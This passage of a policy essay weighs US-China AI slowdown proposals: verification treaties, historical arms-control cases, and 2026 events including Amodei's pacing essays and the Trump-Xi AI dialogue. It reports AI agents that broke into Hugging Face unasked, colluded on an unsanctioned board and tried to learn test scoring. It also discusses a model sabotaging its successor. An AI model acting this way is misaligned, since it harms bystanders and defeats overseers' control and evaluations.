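But the draft gives inspectors access only if the council approves the inspection by consensus. Once approved, they can enter within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. China could therefore veto an inspection of the aluminium works, and the United States could veto one at a site in Nevada. This is a serious gap because, although a veto would look suspicious, the other government would have to rely on its own intelligence.

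### Better algorithms

The training times in the table hold only if nobody finds a better method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 1,000 chips could finish in about seven weeks a training run that would take them 32 years with 2025 methods. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it to a seventh.

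The draft treaty therefore bans research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allows work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. Governments have restricted nuclear research, but AI research is harder to restrict because it doesn't require a controlled material like uranium and millions of people know the basics. The researchers concede that such a ban is normally a bad idea.

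Under Plan A, most progress would come from more computing power, and companies would have to publish their methods, so that nobody would gain much by inventing a secret one. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would help safety, because people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. But people running a hidden project could use the same publications, and a published method can't be taken back. The draft treaty is therefore more convincing on this point, provided its restrictions can work.

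### Would either country keep its word?

China would have reasons to sign an agreement that held both countries to the same level, since that would remove the American lead. It would also have reasons to cheat, especially if its leaders thought the United States was cheating.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In its scenario, a hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has 200 million by early 2029. If the estimate is right, a country that cheated would have to hide its project for years without knowing whether it would succeed.

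That estimate may be too optimistic. In the same scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030. And if 500,000 chips could work together efficiently, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about three weeks. The project replies that research requires many experiments as well as a final run, and that the cheat would have only 1/400 of the world's computing power. This is reasonable, but it depends on how much a hidden project can learn from published research.

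Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an agreement can't work without trust. Each side must trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and believe that inspections aren't a cover for spying. Friedman also points out that, by the project's own account, many of the systems it needs don't exist yet.

Beijing has just as much reason to worry about Washington. The United States has more chips to hide, and the draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a project. American presidents also abandon agreements, as when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it.

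Enforcement is also a problem. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for attacking a violator, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to let the other bomb its data centres just because they had agreed in a treaty that such attacks weren't provocative. If either country violated the treaty, the risk of war would be the same as under a threat of sabotage without a treaty.

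If the United States or China breaks an agreement to slow down, the realistic punishment is that the other country resumes developing AI. That can be enough if inspectors catch the cheating early, because the cheater will have lost the agreement and gained little. It fails if the cheater is already close to superintelligence when inspectors find out, which is another reason to start an agreement while superintelligence is still far off.

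### A failure in 1946 and a success in 1987

The Baruch Plan shows how an agreement can fail before anyone has a chance to cheat. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activity worldwide, from uranium mining onwards. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

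The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Otherwise it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States stayed armed. It abstained when the United Nations commission approved the plan that December, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Aschenbrenner's proposal to negotiate once an American victory is clear would put China in much the same position. Under the draft treaty, both countries would stop at the same time and each would keep a veto. These terms make the treaty easier for China to accept than the Baruch Plan was for the Soviet Union, but they make violations harder to punish.

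The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked much better. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in under four years and allowed each other's inspectors to watch. Inspectors could stay at the gates of designated missile factories for up to 13 years, where they could weigh large vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

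Inspectors could check compliance from the factory gate because a missile is large and, unlike a data centre, has only one purpose. The treaty also had the safety margin that Aschenbrenner saw in the nuclear cuts of the 1980s, because neither side could gain much by cheating. An AI agreement would need a similar margin, and whether it had one would depend largely on how long a hidden project would take.

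### What waiting would cost

A slowdown could delay medical discoveries that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of human extinction. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 3.75 points.

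AI researchers' typical estimate of the risk of extinction was about 5%. Reducing that by 0.75 percentage points in ten years seems plausible, but reducing it by 3.75 points would take a very successful decade of safety research.

The proposals would also delay different things. The draft treaty would stop general-purpose AI from improving but let people keep using existing models and develop specialised medical ones. Plan A would delay much less, and many people would still find its pace too fast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy under Plan A would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

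Alexander adds that a very long delay has its own risks, because other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue. He thinks these considerations favour a delay of decades at most.

Another objection is that the body enforcing a slowdown would have too much power. The draft treaty would put most AI chips in monitored sites, track researchers and give two governments control of the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse such a system, but reply that without it, perhaps one to ten people at a single company could control a superintelligence. This is a good answer for a treaty that prevents anyone from building superintelligence, but a weaker one for Plan A, in which the two governments supervise increasingly powerful AI.

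*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of a deal, because it describes in detail how to monitor computing power but has no procedures for making decisions. If Washington wanted to raise the ceiling and Beijing refused, it isn't clear which side would prevail. Under the draft treaty, the existing limits would stay in force.

MacAskill tentatively favors an international project to build AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds this more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, partly because it would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. But China would be less likely to join, which could lead to the race that the project is meant to prevent.

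### Cooperation that needs less trust

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their treaty soon, so they suggest smaller steps. The two countries could promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids. Later, they could warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems without revealing model weights or algorithms.

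They could also share testing methods. If American researchers have a good test for whether a model would help a terrorist make a virus, they have good reason to want Chinese laboratories to use it. Scher and colleagues propose common standards of this kind for models that anyone can download. Such a test usually reveals little about how to build a better model. Some tests are riskier to share, because a laboratory can train a model to pass a test of research ability, and the questions in a biological test may themselves be dangerous.

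Joint alignment research carries more risk of helping a rival. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and the method also helped turn language models into useful products. An American company that shared its next alignment method might help a Chinese competitor in the same way. Rendall and colleagues, who favour sharing solutions to alignment, would accept some of that risk.

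Monitoring equipment may be the best subject for early joint work, because both countries would need to examine it for hidden weaknesses before trusting it. Designing a network tap would not help either one train a stronger model, and they could begin without slowing down. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chips with secure monitoring built in. If governments wait for a crisis before starting, they may want an agreement before they have the equipment to check it.

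## 2026: AI companies ask for a slower pace and the two governments begin to talk

At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei was asking Washington to hold China back but wasn't yet asking American companies to slow down. In January, six weeks after Trump approved H200 sales, Amodei said at Davos that exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China would be like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026).

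The comparison goes further than his argument needs. A warhead is a finished weapon with one purpose, whereas a hospital can use an AI chip as easily as an army can. Uranium would be a closer comparison, since it can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and a country needs much more than uranium to build either. The comparison also works only if AI will bring decisive power, which is the point in dispute.

Amodei's timeline matters more than his choice of weapon. In an essay from about the same time, which Quartz reported, he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away". If so, chips sold in 2026 would still be running when it arrived. David Sacks's case for selling them concerns later years, so it is much stronger if powerful AI is a decade away.

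### Safety tests at home and a coalition abroad

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei asked for binding safety rules, having mostly supported transparency laws until then. The rules would follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Complying would take some time, but the rules would not limit how fast a company could develop models that kept passing.

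He was as combative on foreign policy as before. He imagined a nation with 100 million AI geniuses, and assigned 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He wrote that a country whose AI was three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Like Aschenbrenner's comparison with Iraq, this leaves out nuclear weapons. Three years is also three to six times the lead over China that Amodei estimated the United States had in 2026.

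Amodei rejected Sacks's idea of winning and returned to his 2024 plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would use AI to defend one another, and countries wanting to join would have to meet standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. The Decoder's headline, "Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook", seems fair.

Although its officials warned against delay, the Trump administration supported some restraints on AI. Amodei thanked it for an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI. The same month, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

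### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

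In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

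The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend and harm a bystander. It is weaker evidence that they would try to seize power, because these agents had the narrow aim of learning how a test was scored. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is a guess about capabilities that he offered as a worry. But in early 2025 he had told people who wanted a pause to produce a convincing demonstration of the danger, and the attack resembles one. It also happened at an American company that was ahead of its Chinese rivals, so a bigger national lead wouldn't have prevented it.

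Others inside the companies were alarmed too. On September 6, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In an X post that had 172 million views, Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

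### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay on September 12. Besides the Hugging Face attack, his other reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Proponents of racing had long cited this possibility as a reason to hurry, since the first country to reach it might gain a permanent lead. Amodei was now more worried that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Both concerns can be valid, and his plan tries to address both.

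The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
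3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

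Amodei argues that safety researchers now have advanced models to study but lack time. This removes one of the best arguments for speed, which was that researchers needed such models for their work.

Embedded evaluators could also help with diplomacy. Washington can't credibly promise Beijing that American laboratories will show restraint unless someone inside them can confirm that they do. Chinese officials might not trust an American evaluator, but without one they would have only the companies' word.

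### How much time the lead can buy

Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese firms that use foreign data centres remotely. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects might pull ahead.

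That limit is hard to reconcile with his aim. He wanted an extra year or two, but estimated the American lead at 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months and companies use all of it for safety work, they get at least three months less than he wanted, and the two countries end up level. In early 2025 Amodei had described that position as the most dangerous, because neither country could then risk slowing down.

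The missing months could come from holding China back, from an agreement, or from China's dependence on American work. If American work accounts for half of Chinese progress, a nine-month lead would last 18 months, which is enough for the lower half of Amodei's range. But the full 18 months is optimistic, because Chinese laboratories might rely more on their own research as the supply of American ideas ran out.

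### Who agreed to slow down

By the evening of September 12 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

Sam Altman wanted the US government to help coordinate a slowdown. He told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Such a deal would be a third option, which Altman had ruled out in 2024 when he wrote that the world would follow either the United States or its authoritarian rivals.

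Elon Musk's support was less specific. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports only that Altman and Musk echoed Amodei's call to slow the rate of advance.

A company that promises to slow down if its competitors do gives up nothing until they slow down. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, predicted that no company would actually slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running". His view is cynical, but it describes the expected outcome of a prisoner's dilemma when no one can enforce an agreement. This helps explain why Altman and Amodei both wanted the government involved.

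### Washington's reply

On September 14 Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also called Huang, who was speaking on stage and put the president on speakerphone. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience, according to Forlini.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the next day that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves. Amodei, however, had not proposed a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more moderate. According to Qi, who cites Reuters, he said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

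Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage of the essay that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes. They disagree about whether America has time to be careful. That depends on the size of America's lead and how much time each precaution would take, and Johnson and Bessent don't seem to have offered a figure for either.

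### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington was seeking "technological hegemony". As Stan observes, the ministry was treating an executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would only hamper sound global governance of AI.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the most substantial objection. He said Amodei accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation but was openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and didn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

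The United States has combined cooperation with containment before. During the Cold War it signed arms treaties with Moscow while it and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. But the two sides had roughly equal nuclear arsenals when they agreed to limit them. Amodei would ask China to accept limits while it was behind, and would keep restricting the chips it needs to catch up. Washington might still be able to bargain with chip controls by offering to relax them in return for inspections, but in his essays Amodei treats them as something to keep during any negotiations.

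Some critics thought the call was commercially motivated. Brosi Babic of the University of Hong Kong called it "self-serving editorializing" from a company with a vanishing market lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. But Amodei had said in Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese company. If so, holding back Chinese laboratories would win Anthropic few contracts in the short run, though Anthropic could still lose customers who download a free Chinese model without asking for bids.

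Qi attributes the American calls to anxiety about China catching up, and cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. That figure is a weak guide to timing, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close, especially near the top of a scale.

### Is the premise about China sound?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard considers the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, whether the advantage would survive countermeasures, and whether it would last after the next model came out. AI that directs drones, for example, is of limited use to a country that can't build the drones.

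These are good questions, and Amodei's point about 100 million geniuses leaves them open. China's industrial strength weakens the idea that the best model decides everything, but it would also help China turn a good model into weapons quickly.

Bauschard is less fair in accusing Amodei of forgetting about loss of control when he discusses China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that if they avoid those risks they could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei also calls these "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That claim is awkward because he had just described an American company's agents attacking a bystander, and admitted that similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

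Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, and notes that he told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China". But in the same round of interviews Amodei suggested a modest first agreement, under which neither country would use AI to develop biological weapons. That agreement would be hard to verify, but both governments would probably find it easier to accept than a limit on how fast they develop AI.

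### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before Xi visited Washington in late September, Paul Triolo warned Forlini that an agreement on AI was "a long way" off, because the two governments hadn't settled basic questions such as which models to test and how.

Trump and Xi set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. They also agreed to establish a channel for communicating about "SI incidents".

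Trump prefers to call AI of every kind, including chatbots, "super intelligence", or SI. He does not use the term to mean AI far more capable than people. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. But the statement from China's State Council, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and refers to "AI incidents".

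The two governments otherwise announced almost the same thing, so the agreement is real, but it is small. Neither statement on AI limits development or provides for inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and adds that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

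A channel for incidents could be valuable in a case like the one in July. Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers can tell that the attack comes from American computers, but not whether anyone ordered it. If American officials call within the hour, they can explain what happened, shut down the agents and help the Chinese block them. Without a call, Beijing might reasonably assume the attack was deliberate and retaliate.

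But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. If the two countries ever adopted deterrence by sabotage, either could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. To convince Beijing, American officials would need evidence, such as the agents' records, and someone Beijing had reason to believe. They would also have to learn of the incident quickly from the company responsible. The announced sentences don't define an incident or set a deadline for governments to report one.

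### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

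1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. It should also make sure that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

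The accord is voluntary, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Without these standards, the audits would mean little, because an auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is weak.

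None of the four layers slows anyone down. They could still reduce the pressure to race, because a company is more likely to be careful if it knows its competitors are. That would require the companies to see one another's audit results, but under the accord the auditors report to each company's own board.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Other news that day suggests that commercial pressure remained strong. OpenAI launched more independent AI products. The *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Details also emerged of Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, in a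 document that warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and the accord in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a federal law that would go further. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. To limit the speed of development, it would let the government block companies from training or releasing models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones.

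The waiting period targets the loop in which AI builds better AI. The company could sell the new model immediately, but its researchers would have to keep using the old one while they checked the new one for faults. A model with a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor would then have less chance to do so before anyone noticed.

Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

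The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, calculated how much time these measures would buy. In its reply, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The project suspects that its model slightly underestimates the delay. Waiting periods do better:

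| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. Even on that assumption, the longer wait would provide at most five months of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. That delay is also shorter than an American lead of 6 to 12 months, so an official who thinks the lead is that long can't easily object that the rule would let China win.

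The two sides disagree more fundamentally about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says little in Part 2 about agreements with China. The AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with Beijing. Better chip controls and a domestic law might provide the year or two that Amodei thinks is enough, but no plausible American lead is long enough for the slowdown the project thinks is necessary.

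They also differ on how to slow down. The project would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure without deciding whether a model is dangerous, but this would slow harmless research too. Amodei's approach would hold back only models that lack adequate safeguards, but it relies on safety tests that Anthropic itself has found inconclusive.

### Pausing, and who goes first

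In Part 2, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that AI would bring great benefits and that he thought it could be built safely.

A week later he seemed more open to the idea. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he would support a pause in frontier development if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, but he warned against unilateral American delays. The two statements are compatible if he opposes a pause mainly because China wouldn't join. But this doesn't account for his other reasons, since a global freeze would postpone AI's benefits as much as any other pause.

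Lifland wants the United States to pause before negotiating, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. Amodei would want China's verified agreement before any pause began. Amodei's approach protects the American lead if the talks fail, but it gives China little reason to believe the talks are sincere, as the reaction in September showed. A six-week delay by one company is probably too small to change that.

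Amodei argues that competition with China does not rule out precautions, because the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable ones and has other ways to restrain China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. Amodei says that a leading company is best placed to pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks that this influence does not justify the faster progress if even the safest company's practices are far from good enough.

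### What survived of the case for racing

Amodei's advice changed more than that of anyone else in the debate, and it shows which parts of the argument were easiest to give up:

| | Pace of American AI | Chips for China | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to early 2025 | Scale up quickly, using the lead to make time for safety | Withhold them | Worth trying, but unlikely to achieve much |
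| June 2026 | No speed limit, but block models that fail safety tests | Tighten the controls | China could join the democracies' coalition if it met their standards |
| September 2026 | Slow down, by no more than the American lead | Tighten the controls | Attempt it, if both sides can verify it |
| November and December 2026 | Slow down by law; pause only in a verified global freeze | Keep the controls | Pursue it without relaxing the controls |

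Only his views on pace changed much. He still believed that powerful AI was near, that it would decide the balance of power, and that an authoritarian state must not get it first. In 2024 those beliefs led him to recommend scaling up quickly. By late 2026 he used them to argue for a limit on how far the United States should slow down. OpenAI moved in a similar direction. In 2025 it told the government that safety cooperation should be purely voluntary, but it later asked the government to help coordinate a slowdown.

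Officials still accepted almost all of the case for racing. Trump, Johnson and Bessent continued to put staying ahead of China first, and the accord left the pace of development to the companies. But the companies could no longer agree on a coordinated pace without the government, and they said that a slowdown long enough to matter would eventually need China to take part. By then the two governments had agreed to exchange views and report accidents, but they had not announced any work on the inspections that Amodei had made his condition for a pause.
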